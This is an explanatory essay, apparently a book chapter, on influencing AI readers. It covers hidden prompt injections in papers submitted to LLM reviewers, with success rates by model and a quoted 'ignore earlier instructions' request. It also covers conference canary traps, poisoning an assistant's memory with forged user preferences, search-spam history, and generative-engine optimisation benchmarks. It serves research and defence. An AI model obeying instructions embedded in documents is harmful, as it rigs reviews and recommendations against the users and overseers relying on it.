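The first tests gave conflicting results on whether these requests work. *Publish to Perish* (August 2025) described a small trial that added one of the requests found in real papers to two other papers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o review them five times. The model still listed weaknesses. It had also scored both papers at 8 or above without the request, which left little room for the scores to rise.

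In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) ran a much larger test on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. One short passage calling the paper very good and asking for high scores raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate from 54% to 100%. An equivalent passage calling the paper very bad lowered the rate to zero. A few weaker models barely reacted, but they also tended to ignore the reviewing instructions, often giving scores that don't exist on ICLR's scale. Keuper suggests that the ability to follow instructions precisely makes a model vulnerable.

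Keuper's baseline figures also bear on the authors' claim of self-defence. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 43% of their scores. Without hidden text, seven of the ten models favoured acceptance more often than that, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 94% of its scores. An author whose careless reviewer used a chatbot was therefore more likely to benefit than to suffer, at least with the popular models of 2025. The anonymous author may still have been unlucky.

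Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, also tested GPT-5-mini, on 1,441 papers, and found that general requests for a good review had only minor effects. Instructions aimed at particular parts of the review form, such as the rating, worked much better. The difference from Keuper's result may be due to the researchers' prompt, which told the model to look for weaknesses as carefully as for strengths and gave it a sample paper for each possible score as a standard of comparison. Similarly, Lin noticed in his own trials that hidden requests had no effect once the user had explicitly asked for criticism. Asking for a careful review may therefore give users some protection.

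Results from 2026 show large differences between developers' models. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) hid the same instruction in 898 papers, telling the reviewer to ignore earlier instructions and review positively, then gave the papers to twelve models. Among papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, they counted how many it scored 8 or higher with it.

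| Model (release) | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2023 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (May 2026) | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |

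Newer models are not always harder to fool. Google's small models hardly changed over a year, while OpenAI's improved greatly. GPT-5.4's results also weaken Keuper's suggestion, because it follows its user's instructions well but mostly ignored the one in the paper. But *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write persuasive instructions suited to each paper, and reports that these did transfer to GPT-5.4 and to Gemini models. In a simpler test on 100 papers, its hidden instructions raised the average score across five older models from 5.72 to 7.33. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's score rose most, from 4.23 to 8.49, which would turn a clear rejection into a clear acceptance.

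In *Beyond Imitation* (October 2026), Teo, Yamada and colleagues tested complete reviewing systems on 50 rejected papers and found that hidden text strongly influenced every system. The mean score from their own system rose by only 0.26, but the change varied widely between papers. In eight cases the system noticed the hidden text and usually treated it as a severe ethical violation, so the small average increase probably combines some large gains with some heavy penalties.

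Concealment did nothing to persuade the model in Keuper's scoring test. The passage stood in front of the paper as ordinary text, because software that extracts text from a file often passes on white and black words alike. Hiding the text can even work against the author. Teo and colleagues built a system that received each page both as a picture and as text, and they think the mismatch between the two helped it spot the inserted words. Concealment hides the text from the reviewer, the editor and the other authors, who might object to it.

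### Organisers who hid text of their own

ICML's 2025 statement had made an exception for hidden text that detects reviewers' use of AI, and in 2026 the conference used this method. It let reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models entirely and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the strict one. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers then added an instruction to every submitted paper, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review.

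The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, which allows about 14 billion pairs. If a reviewer wrote the whole review personally and happened to use ten phrases from the list, the chance that those ten included both phrases in the chosen pair would be about 1 in 320 million. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole conference at 0.0001. A person also checked each flagged review in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

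The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, from reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. Authors had to nominate a "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper, who would review other people's work in return. ICML rejected the papers whose nominees broke the rule, including those with co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

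Agarwal and colleagues originally wrote that the 497 rejected papers belonged to 506 reciprocal reviewers, but corrected this to 398 on 26 March. The figure of 506 is still correct for everyone who submitted at least one flagged review. Of these people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers then under consideration, and their violations led to the 497 rejections. The other 108 had no such role, so their violations did not lead to any rejections.

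NeurIPS set a similar trap a few months later and met more resistance. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found the instructions because he sometimes converts papers to a different file format, which makes some hidden text visible. He assumed that the authors had planted the instructions and rejected the first paper. He reversed the rejection only after he found similar text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online. Auer objects that presuming bad faith in this way damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey, who found the text in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own, called the trap a poor mechanism that doesn't address the larger problems of peer review.

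Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers who paste in AI text without any effort. Both reactions may be accurate, because ICML asked its reviewers which rule they wanted to work under, while NeurIPS imposed one ban on everyone. NeurIPS declined to discuss its method in detail. A human reviewer could easily write the telltale phrases The Transmitter quotes, such as "The claims of the paper", so it matters a lot how the organisers rule out coincidence.

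### Purpose, authority or consent

ICML's hidden instruction and the Waseda professor's use the same technique on the same kind of reader, so if hiding instructions were wrong in itself, both would be wrong. The clearest difference is that when a model obeys ICML's instruction, the paper's score doesn't change and the review gains two odd phrases that reveal how the reviewer produced it. The professor's instruction changes the score without giving any sign that the reviewer used a model.

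Whether an instruction is acceptable therefore depends largely on its purpose, as ICML's 2025 statement implies. But people can misdescribe their purposes, and the professor claimed the same one as the conference. It is safer to judge an instruction by what it would achieve if it worked than by what its author says it was for. A reader with nothing but the text can often work out that effect.

Authority also matters, though less. Taken literally, ICML's 2026 definition of prompt injection covers the conference's own trap, since the organisers inserted specially crafted text to manipulate language models. But the rule binds only authors. Under the 2025 statement, an author could have hidden a harmless request for a risotto recipe to catch an AI reviewer, but in 2026 the same request might get all of that author's submissions rejected. The distinction is practical, because the organisers run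 the process and can check a suspicious review, tell reviewers whom not to blame and correct their own mistakes, whereas thousands of authors setting private traps would cause chaos. Authority isn't enough by itself, however. If ICML had hidden an instruction to mark down papers from a laboratory it disliked, its control of the process would have made the manipulation worse.

Consent is harder to assess because several groups are involved. The reviewers under ICML's strict policy had promised not to use AI. They had not agreed to a trap by doing so, but the method was public for nearly the whole reviewing period, and a reviewer who kept the promise lost nothing. For a reviewer who used a chatbot anyway, the trap works against the person the AI is directly working for. This would normally count heavily against a text, but here the user has no claim to the AI's help because they promised the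 conference not to use it, and the conference also relies on the review.

The papers' authors made no such promise, and some of them risked a rejection like the one Auer gave, over words in their papers that they hadn't written. Their complaint is reasonable even if the trap was justified, and the NeurIPS organisers partly conceded it by telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers. The best case for the traps is that they don't affect the verdict, the people responsible for the process set them, and they catch only people who broke a rule they knew about. Authors' hidden requests for praise meet none of these conditions.

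### The same request in plain sight

Suppose the purifier company takes its white sentence saying that AI assistants should recommend this purifier, changes it to black, and prints it under the product's name. Everyone can now read it, so a user who wonders why the assistant chose this purifier can find a likely cause on the page, and a rival can complain about it.

Evidential weight is how far a feature of a text should move a reader, given how much more often the feature occurs when the claim is true than when it is false. The request for a recommendation has almost none, because every seller would like to be recommended, whether its purifier is good or bad. An AI reader that understood this would ignore the request, as a voter ignores "Vote for me" on a leaflet. Some AI developers tell their models to treat instructions in a document as information, not orders. But Keuper's models received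 the request as plain text and many obeyed it, so we can't assume that every shopping assistant would ignore it. If an assistant obeys, the user gets the same rigged comparison as with version F.

So making the request visible removes the concealment but not the main problem. The verdict is still unearned, because it comes from the instruction rather than the product's merits. The company has behaved less badly, though, because it has exposed itself to correction. That matters in court, where each side has to be able to answer what the other submits and can't answer text it doesn't know about. In August 2026 the technology blog Techdirt reported on a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions to AI tools in court filings and, when caught, hid more. A Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, had warned a year earlier about "guidance to the court's tool that the judge never sees".

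Hidden text and instructions to an AI are each acceptable in some cases. Most visitors never see the machine-readable labels on a product page, but a company can honestly state there that the purifier runs at 28 decibels. A visible note asking assistants to mention that this figure applies to the lowest setting is an instruction that helps the user. Influence can also be objectionable without hidden text or instructions. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, raised AI reviewers' scores just by rewording abstracts. Version F is wrong mainly because it is meant to replace the comparison the user asked for. Hiding the sentence also deprives people of the chance to notice it, and is good evidence that the company expected them to mind.

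### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

Some assistants keep notes about their users between conversations, for instance that someone lives in a small flat or is allergic to cats. An advocate could write a page designed to make the assistant record that the user trusts a certain brand, and so influence every later answer on the subject rather than a single recommendation. Marketers are already aware of the broader problem. Virji (2026), in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, warns that hidden instructions are influencing which vendors assistants choose, without their users' knowledge.

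A planted preference is harder to discover than version F's sentence. Suppose a user reads an article about pollen in March, and a hidden instruction in it leads the assistant to note a preference for one maker of air purifiers. When the user asks for a purifier in October, the assistant may search honestly and cite only accurate pages but still favour that maker. The user could open every link in the answer and find nothing wrong, because the cause is in the assistant's notes, which many people never look at.

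Planting a note that the user prefers the company's products also involves a false claim about the user, whereas a request such as "Rank this purifier first" only expresses what the company wants. An assistant that relies on the note is trying to respect the wishes of the person it works for, as it should, but the company has forged those wishes. Once the note exists, better resistance to commands in documents won't necessarily help, because the assistant has good reason to trust its own record of what the user said.

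Printing the instruction visibly in the article would help only a little, since readers may not realise that their assistant could store it. The user's consent would make it acceptable, because people are entitled to favour a brand for any reason or none, and to tell their assistant so. If the company offered a button clearly labelled with what it would add to the assistant's memory, and the user pressed it, the note would be true and the user could later delete it. The assistant might then recommend a slightly worse purifier, but it would be following the user's real preference.

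## How search engines separated optimization from spam

The white sentence in version F is an old trick. Long before chatbots, website owners hid white words on white backgrounds to influence the programs that rank search results. By February 2005, Google's *Webmaster Guidelines* warned against it. But Google accepted some writing for machines, and the same guidelines advised site owners to think about the words people would search for and use them on the page.

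Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* defines spam as imitating the signals of a high-quality page without delivering the quality. A ranking signal is any feature that a search engine treats as evidence that a page is good or relevant, such as a link from another website. It is useful evidence only while good pages have it more often than bad ones. Acceptable optimization makes a good page easier to recognise, while spam adds the same signals to a bad page. When enough people do this, the signals no longer help search engines identify good pages.

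### Words, links and cloaking

Early search engines relied heavily on the words on a page. A page that mentions air purifiers several times is more likely to be about them than one that mentions them once, so repetition raised a page's rank. Site owners responded with keyword stuffing, which meant repeating a phrase many times or listing every city where a company hoped to find customers. Better formulas removed most of the benefit of repetition. In BM25 with a typical setting, and leaving page length aside, a word that appears once scores 1 point, a word that appears ten times scores 1.96, and no word can score more than 2.2. Google now treats repetition as spam when it makes the text sound unnatural, so a shop can still use the word "purifier" wherever a sentence needs it.

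Links were harder to fake at first. Google's founders reasoned that people link to pages they find useful, and in 1998 they published PageRank, a score that treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from high-scoring pages. In its original form, with the usual setting, the score of a page A is

PR(A) = 0.15 + 0.85 × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, and C is the number of links on each of them. An average page scores about 1, and a page that nobody links to scores 0.15. That small starting score was enough to exploit. Someone who creates 1,000 worthless pages, each with a single link to a shop, raises the shop's score to 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 × 0.15, or about 128. Such a network is called a link farm. Companies with more money could buy links from established websites instead.

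In February 2011 the *New York Times* reported that the American department store J.C. Penney had ranked first for months in searches such as "dresses" and "area rugs", with the help of thousands of apparently paid links on unrelated websites. Google manually demoted the store, which fell within two hours from first place to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage". J.C. Penney denied knowing about the links and fired its SEO firm. Google still allows companies to buy links as advertising if the page's code marks them as "nofollow" or "sponsored". These links can still bring visitors to the advertiser's site, but Google doesn't count them as endorsements when it ranks pages.

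Cloaking means showing a search engine a different page from the one people see. A crawler, the program that collects pages for an engine, normally identifies itself when it requests a page, so a website can send it a different one. Google gives the example of a site that shows the engine a page about travel and visitors a page about discount drugs. Cloaking undermines every other signal, because the engine measures them all on the wrong page. An engine can detect cloaking by requesting the page again as an ordinary browser would and comparing the two versions.

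BMW's German website did something similar with redirects. It gave crawlers pages full of words such as "Gebrauchtwagen" (used car), while a script sent human visitors to a glossier page with far less text. Google removed the site from its results in February 2006 and readmitted it within days, after BMW took the pages down. BMW does sell used cars, so visitors may not have been disappointed. The offence was that Google had ranked a page no visitor would read, so neither Google nor BMW's competitors could trust the ranking.

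### For people or for rankings

In 2005 Google also suggested that site owners ask themselves, "Would I do this if search engines didn't exist?", and consider whether they would feel comfortable explaining their methods to a competing website. Taken literally, the first test is too strict. It would rule out robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to skip, which the same guidelines recommended but nobody would need without search engines.

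Google later changed its instruction to make pages "for users" to "primarily for users". Cutts, one of the guidelines' main authors, explained the extra word in *Improved SEO documentation galore!*. He had meant the rule mainly to discourage cloaking, but some people read it as a ban on doing anything for search engines that they wouldn't also do for visitors. He considered it fine, for instance, to write a description that visitors never see on the page but that a search engine can show in its results.

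The word "primarily" made main purpose the test. Google (2022) called SEO helpful when site owners apply it to "people-first content", and warned that searchers tend to be dissatisfied with content written mainly for search traffic. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced policies against three further practices. "Scaled content abuse" is mass-producing pages mainly to influence rankings, whether software or people write them. "Expired domain abuse" is buying a lapsed web address for its old reputation, for example to put casino pages on a former primary school's site. "Site reputation abuse" is publishing an outsider's page on a well-ranked website mainly to benefit from its reputation.

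A rule about purpose has the same problem as Gorin's and Klenk's accounts of manipulation, because a search engine can observe pages but not motives. Google's reviewers therefore look for outward signs. In site reputation cases, they consider whether an article matches the host site's design, whether it names an author and whether other sites carry the same text, and no single sign is decisive. Google would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oils on a business magazine's site if the article copied a marketplace's text and the site's menus didn't link to it. It would probably leave alone a signed cooking column with clearly marked affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission.

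In the European Economic Area, however, Google may rank the outsider's section separately from the rest of the site, but it doesn't impose a penalty. This removes the advantage the section gets from the site without requiring anyone to prove a bad motive, which seems a better remedy when the purpose is in doubt.

### Google's rules for AI answers

In May 2026 Google extended its definition of spam to attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses" in its search. PPC Land (2026) reported that the change clarified existing rules and added no new ones. Version F would have broken the rules even before the change, because Google's first example of hidden text is white text on a white background.

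Google applies the older principles in its guide to AI answers. It counts publishing a separate page for every way an AI might reword a question as scaled content abuse if the main aim is to influence the answers. It also tells site owners that they don't need to cut their text into small pieces or write in a special style for AI. In doubtful cases, it advises them to ask whether visitors would find the content satisfying.

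Google doesn't define "manipulate", and its list of forbidden practices is little help with some versions of the purifier page. Version B is plainly acceptable, and version E might fall under the ban on false information about a product. But version C's confident tone and version D's omission of the rivals' advantages aren't on the list. This gap did less harm when search engines produced only lists of links. Spam rules governed which pages got a visitor's attention, and the visitor then read the page and judged its argument. An AI reader both chooses the pages and judges their arguments, so a page's prose can affect the verdict before the user reads it.

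### Old spam in AI search engines

The older techniques work badly in AI search. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of a search query and a website that had reached Google's top 50 for that query through black-hat SEO (methods that break search engines' rules). The set included 200 pairs for each of five techniques: keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirection through reputable sites, and "semantic confusion", which mixes illicit promotion into copied legitimate text. They ran each query three times on nine AI search systems and recorded at what point the spam site dropped out.

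On average, 15.7% of attempts ended before any search ran. Retrieval excluded 98.2% of the spam sites in the remaining attempts, and the writing step excluded 85.2% of the sites that were retrieved. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 8,430 would reach the search, 152 would pass retrieval and 22 would end in a citation, which gives the overall blocking rate of 99.78%.

These figures don't show that the systems recognised spam. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, and in more than two thirds of those cases it had treated the query as a statement rather than a search request. When Chen and colleagues ran the systems' reworded queries through Google, 98% no longer brought up the spam site, but an honest page might have disappeared as well.

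In Chen and Koudas's data, only 3% of ChatGPT's 26 pages per question, or less than one page, were in Google's top 50. ChatGPT therefore missed at least 98% of the pages that Google ranked there, most of which were presumably honest. That figure is only roughly comparable to the 98.2% for spam, which comes from seven other systems and very different queries, but it suggests that much of the apparent protection comes from the small overlap between Google's results and those of AI search systems. The writing step is better evidence of judgement, because the system had already found the spam page and usually left it out, but few spam pages got that far. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5, were also old by the standards of late 2026.

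Chen and colleagues then tested seven tactics designed for AI search. They built 450 websites in nine groups of 50, with one group for each tactic, one for semantic confusion and one left plain. They asked AI systems for product recommendations from these sites alone and counted each group's share of the results, which would be about 11% if the tactics made no difference. ChatGPT's and Gemini's models did not open the sites, which left seven systems.

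On the AI search engine Perplexity, plain sites made up 7% of the sites retrieved and none of those in the final answers. Sites that used semantic confusion were neither retrieved nor included in the answers. Sites stuffed with guesses at how the engine would reword the question made up 20% of the sites retrieved and 25% of those in the answers. Sites with paragraphs half the usual length did best, at 28% and 38%. The effects varied between systems, and on one called Storm, the shorter paragraphs did worse than the plain text. The sites competed only with one another, so the experiment doesn't show how any tactic would perform on the open web.

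The paper calls all seven tactics attacks, but shortening paragraphs is hardly an attack. It often makes a page easier for people to read, and it doesn't hide or falsify anything. Guessing the engine's queries is much closer to spam, since it amounts to keyword stuffing with sentences that only a machine will type. A defence that penalised both tactics equally would also penalise ordinary editing.

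### One answer and no label

AI search lacks some safeguards of ordinary search. When a spammer reached third place in a list of results, the user could still compare the other links. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) points out that manipulating a traditional engine changes the rank of a single document, whereas an AI search engine puts the manipulated page into the same prompt as its rivals. One page can therefore influence what the model writes about the others.

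The choice of sources can also be unstable. Wen and colleagues asked seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions, each in its original wording and in a slight paraphrase. For every question, the paraphrase changed which websites the Gemini models cited. A user who asks again to check an answer may therefore get one based on different sources, without knowing why the first ones disappeared. Wen and colleagues propose a panel explaining why an answer used its sources and a button showing alternative evidence. They also want outsiders to audit the engines by asking the same questions repeatedly over several weeks, which they estimate would cost $50 to $300.

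Undisclosed payment is a separate problem. US consumer protection rules require advertisers to label paid advertisements, and search engines mark sponsored results. But an AI reader can retrieve a paid article that looks like an independent review and pass on its recommendation without a label. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) traced 1,985 accounts in a network in China that publishes such articles for paying clients. Chinese regulators have named malicious generative engine optimization (GEO) as a form of AI data poisoning.

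Wen and colleagues want platforms to label an answer when its sources carry clear commercial signals, such as affiliate links or the "sponsored" mark that Google requires on paid links. Critics reply that labels would often be wrong and could reduce trust in accurate information. Wen and colleagues partly agree, and would rather miss some paid content than label honest pages. A more serious problem is that labels could reward concealment, because a company could avoid one by not marking its paid links. To prevent this, platforms would also need to demote sources they catch hiding a commercial connection, as Wen and colleagues recommend.

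Disclosure is still necessary with better filtering because much commercial content is accurate. An AI reader could get every fact about the purifier right and still present an advertisement as independent advice.

### Pages that only machines read

In June 2026 Mark Howard, the chief operating officer of the American magazine Time, said that its website shows human visitors the normal pages but gives approved bots the same pages in markdown, a plain text format without the visual design. Ponsford (2026) reported his remarks in *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue*, an article for the British trade publication Press Gazette. Time was also working with brands on content made specifically for the markdown pages. Howard used the phrase "just marketing to the bots" to describe another product, still in development, that would never appear on the web.

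The markdown pages use the basic method of cloaking, where a server recognises a bot and sends it a different version of the page. But Google's definition also requires different content and an intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. Google allows paywalled articles that its crawler can read in full, and text that helps people who use screen readers. A commenter on Cutts's blog asked whether the same content in another format would count as cloaking. It shouldn't, because a user who opens the normal page can read everything the bot read.

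The format's usefulness is less certain. TollBit, which makes Time's copies, says in Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web* that the copies cut the text an AI has to process by 90% on average. The Economist is starting more narrowly, with its marketing copy and business sales material. Search companies are less enthusiastic. Google's John Mueller asked why a language model would want "a page that no user sees", and Fabrice Canel of Microsoft's Bing told site owners that "we rank based on what customers see".

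According to Search Engine Journal, Google staff object that no visitor will complain when a page that only machines read stops working. Nor will visitors complain about false claims on it, because the customers, rivals and journalists who can object to an ordinary web page don't see one that only bots receive. So a markdown copy is reasonable as long as its text matches the original page, which an outside auditor with access to both versions could check.

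The branded content is harder to defend. Howard said that Time already had high "domain authority" with AI bots, and that sending brands' content through the machine-readable pages built on this. That comes close to what Google's site reputation policy forbids. Google allows sponsored articles meant to reach a publication's readers, but Time made this content for bots. However, the policy covers content made by outsiders, and Time makes this material with the brands. The policy also applies only to websites that want to appear in Google's results.

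Suppose the purifier company sponsors a magazine article about sleep and air quality. A coloured banner on the page tells readers who paid for it. Conversion to markdown removes the design, so the disclosure survives only if someone has also put it in the text or in the data attached to the page. Otherwise, the markdown version lacks the fact that matters most for judging the article. This is cloaking in substance, even if every other word is the same, because the AI reader may mistake an advertisement for journalism, and the user will then trust its answer as if it were based on journalism.

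The unpublished product would have no human version to compare it with. Data made only for machines can still be legitimate. Shops already send Google feeds of product information, and Google recommends these feeds to businesses that want to appear in AI answers. A feed that gives the purifier's noise level names the seller as its source, and a shopper can check the figure on the shop's own page. A feed that carried a brand's message under a news magazine's name, with no public copy, would not identify the brand as the source or let readers check what the bots received. Time could fix both problems by publishing everything it sends to the bots and naming the sponsor in the text.

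Howard described these plans at an event attended by executives from rival publishers, so Time seems to pass Google's old test of being comfortable explaining its methods to a competitor. But several of those publishers were developing similar services to sell, so they had less reason to object than the users who rely on the answers or the brands that compete with Time's advertisers. Those users and brands wouldn't be able to see the feed.

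## Accurate content rewritten to suit a model's preferences

Versions B and C of the purifier page don't break Google's spam rules. Every fact on both pages is true, and visitors can read every word. But suppose the company chose version B's headings and laboratory result, and version C's confident tone, because it had found that language models favour them. Each page is then a faithful rewrite, meaning a text optimised for an AI reader that keeps every fact of the original. It is much harder to say what, if anything, is wrong with a faithful rewrite than with one that adds a false claim. The answer depends partly on how the new wording affects a model's verdict.

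### The first experiments

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, used GPT-3.5-turbo to rewrite web pages in nine ways. Five changed only the style, making a page more authoritative in tone, simpler, more fluent, more technical or richer in unusual words. The other four added keywords from the user's question, citations, quotations or statistics. Adding quotations increased a page's share of the answer the most, by 41%, which is the source of the marketers' "up to 40%". More fluent wording increased it by 28%. An authoritative tone increased it by 10%, which Aggarwal and colleagues did not consider significant, and adding keywords reduced it.

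One of their examples comes close to version C. The question was whether the Jacksonville Jaguars, an American football team, had ever reached the Super Bowl. The page said they hadn't and mentioned their four divisional titles. The rewrite called the titles "an impressive feat" and praised the team's determination, and the page's visibility rose by 89%.

In another example, a page about robots at work gained 66% after the model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" over ten years. Nothing in the original sentence supports that number. Aggarwal and colleagues class statistics among the methods that need no extra content, but rephrasing can't add numbers to a page that has none. Martinez points out that the experiment didn't strictly require added statistics and references to be true. The largest gains therefore don't show what faithful rewriting can achieve. The gains from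 fluency and tone are better evidence, because those methods were less likely to lead the model to invent anything.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested which of two conflicting web pages a model's answer follows. They collected real web pages on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave five models one passage for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and recorded how often each passage won, meaning that the model's answer matched it. Adding scientific references to a passage or making its tone more objective had no effect or made it win less often. Making a passage more relevant to the question helped. Adding a single opening sentence stating that the text was about the user's question made the passage win substantially more often, although the sentence contains no evidence for either answer.

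The two studies seem to disagree about citations because they measured different things. A model can copy a quotation or a reference into its answer without agreeing with the page it came from, so a rewrite may get a page more space in an answer without changing the conclusion. Wan and colleagues also withheld web addresses and publication dates, which left the models little except wording to judge a source by. Their result about relevance is still worrying, because a close match with the question gives an AI reader good reason to open a page but no reason to believe it over another page on the same question.

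Models also rated how convincing single passages were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings were only weakly related to which passages won, so a user who asks an AI reader what persuaded it can't count on a correct answer.

### Permitted rewrites and attacks in one test

All these models are old now, and the studies that followed were hard to compare because they mostly used their own prompts and measures. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen methods on the same test. Their benchmark is unrelated to the question set of the same name that Aggarwal and colleagues released in 2023.

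The test uses 729 items, most of them products, in lists of seven to ten. For each item, Nimase and colleagues changed only its description and had a model rank the list in ten random orders, before and after the change. They took the middle rank each time and calculated

rank gain = (old rank − new rank) / (length of the list − 1)

An item that climbs from last to first scores 1. In a list of ten, one place is worth 0.11.

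Some of the methods are attacks. Gradient attacks use the ranking model's internal weights to compute a string of text, often gibberish, that should raise the item's rank. TAP uses a second model to propose persuasive sentences, tests them on the ranking model and refines the ones that work best. The field calls other methods "white-hat", or permitted, rewriting. In these, a model rewrites the description in a fixed style without using the ranking model.

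A permitted rewrite can change a ranking about as much as a good attack can. On the main ranking model, Llama-3.1-8B, the TAP attack gained 0.179 and moved 24% of items into first place, while a white-hat rewrite that combines several styles gained 0.125 and moved 22%. The difference in gain was not statistically significant after Nimase and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The gradient attacks, which use strings of gibberish, gained at most 0.031, though they might do better if the attacker knew the platform's prompt.

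Eight of Aggarwal and colleagues' nine methods appear in both studies:

| Rewriting method | Share of the answer (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Rank gain (Nimase and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.3% | 0 |
| Quotations | 27.2% | 0.105 |
| Statistics | 25.2% | 0.090 |
| Fluent wording | 24.7% | 0.01 |
| Citations | 24.6% | 0.098 |
| Technical terms | 22.7% | 0.02 |
| Simple language | 22.0% | −0.01 |
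| Authoritative tone | 21.3% | 0.083 |
| Unusual words | 20.5% | 0.02 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7% | not tested |

Adding quotations, statistics and citations worked well both for giving a page more space in an answer and for raising a product in a ranking. Fluent wording helped mainly with space in answers, and an authoritative tone helped mainly with rankings, where it raised products by more than half a place on average.

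These figures may change with the test used. When Nimase and colleagues scored one set of attack texts under their own protocol instead of the original script, the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. Martinez reviews an earlier benchmark, C-SEO Bench, in which only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a reliable gain. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of their gains, since it stayed much the same across four language models.

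The table also doesn't cleanly separate faithful rewrites from false ones. Nimase and colleagues didn't check whether the rewrites were true, and a model that sees only a short product description has no real experts or customers to quote. The authoritative tone, which is the best guide to version C's likely effect, moved 9% of items into first place, but some of that may come from boasts such as "the ultimate choice", which version C avoids.

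An older type of reranker, which scores each product separately, also ranked the same rewrites. Quotations raised a product's rank with all four language models but lowered it with the reranker. Perhaps the quotations made the products seem better without making the descriptions more relevant. However, the test used only one reranker, and no people judged the rewrites.

### Rewrites on live web pages

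*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of current systems. Its benchmark, LIVE-GEO, is a public website selling the products of 80 fictional brands. Each brand offers six versions of one product, with identical specifications and almost identical prices. One version has a plain description generated from a template, and each of the other five has a description rewritten by a different method. The researchers gave ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok links to the six pages and asked for a ranking.

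The plain version came first for 2.5% of brands on ChatGPT, 10% on Gemini and none on Grok. By chance, it would have come first for 17%. A method called CORE, which adds text to the description and repeatedly revises it in response to rankings, came first for 66% to 76%. The product names originally showed which method had produced each version, but when the researchers replaced them with neutral names on ChatGPT, CORE still led and the plain version never came first. Wording matters a great deal to these systems when the products are otherwise the same.

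Kong and colleagues conclude that part of the overall gain survives on the live web but that most gains for individual brands do not. Any two of the three systems agreed on the best product for only about half to two thirds of the brands. Gemini's choices were especially unstable. With equal prices and the links in random order, it put CORE first for 83% of brands, but it did so for only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders, one the reverse of the other. Because the systems were given the links, the test doesn't show whether a search would have found any of these pages.

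There are also reasons to discount CORE's lead. Kong and colleagues used ChatGPT's rankings to improve the CORE texts that weren't winning, although they excluded those rankings from the results. Three of them also developed CORE. More importantly, every method rewrote seven customer reviews as well as the description, and a real company that did this would be attributing words to its customers that they didn't write. An automatic check for unsupported numbers flagged 1 of CORE's 80 descriptions and all 80 of the descriptions with added statistics, because the prompt for that method allows hypothetical data. But the check didn't cover the reviews or claims without numbers. It remains unclear how much a company could gain by rewording only its own true statements.

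Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the texts directly and had no web access, ranked the plain version first for 45% of brands and the CORE version first for 3%. CORE's average rank was 5.6 out of 6. This is evidence against the idea that CORE simply writes better pages, because a capable model probably wouldn't rank its versions nearly last if they only made the products easier to understand. CORE's rewrites seem to have some quality that several models favor and at least one disfavors.

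### How far a feature should move a reader

To call a model's response to wording a bias, we need to know how strong the response ought to be. This is the feature's evidential weight, and probability theory gives a rule for it:

new odds = old odds × P(feature if the claim is true) / P(feature if the claim is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI reader is judging whether a purifier is good and starts at even odds. Quotations appear on 60% of the pages for good purifiers and 50% of the pages for poor ones. The ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, so finding a quotation should raise the odds from 1 to 1.2, and the probability from 50% to about 55%. If the odds triple instead, the probability rises to 75%, and the odds are 2.5 times what they should be.

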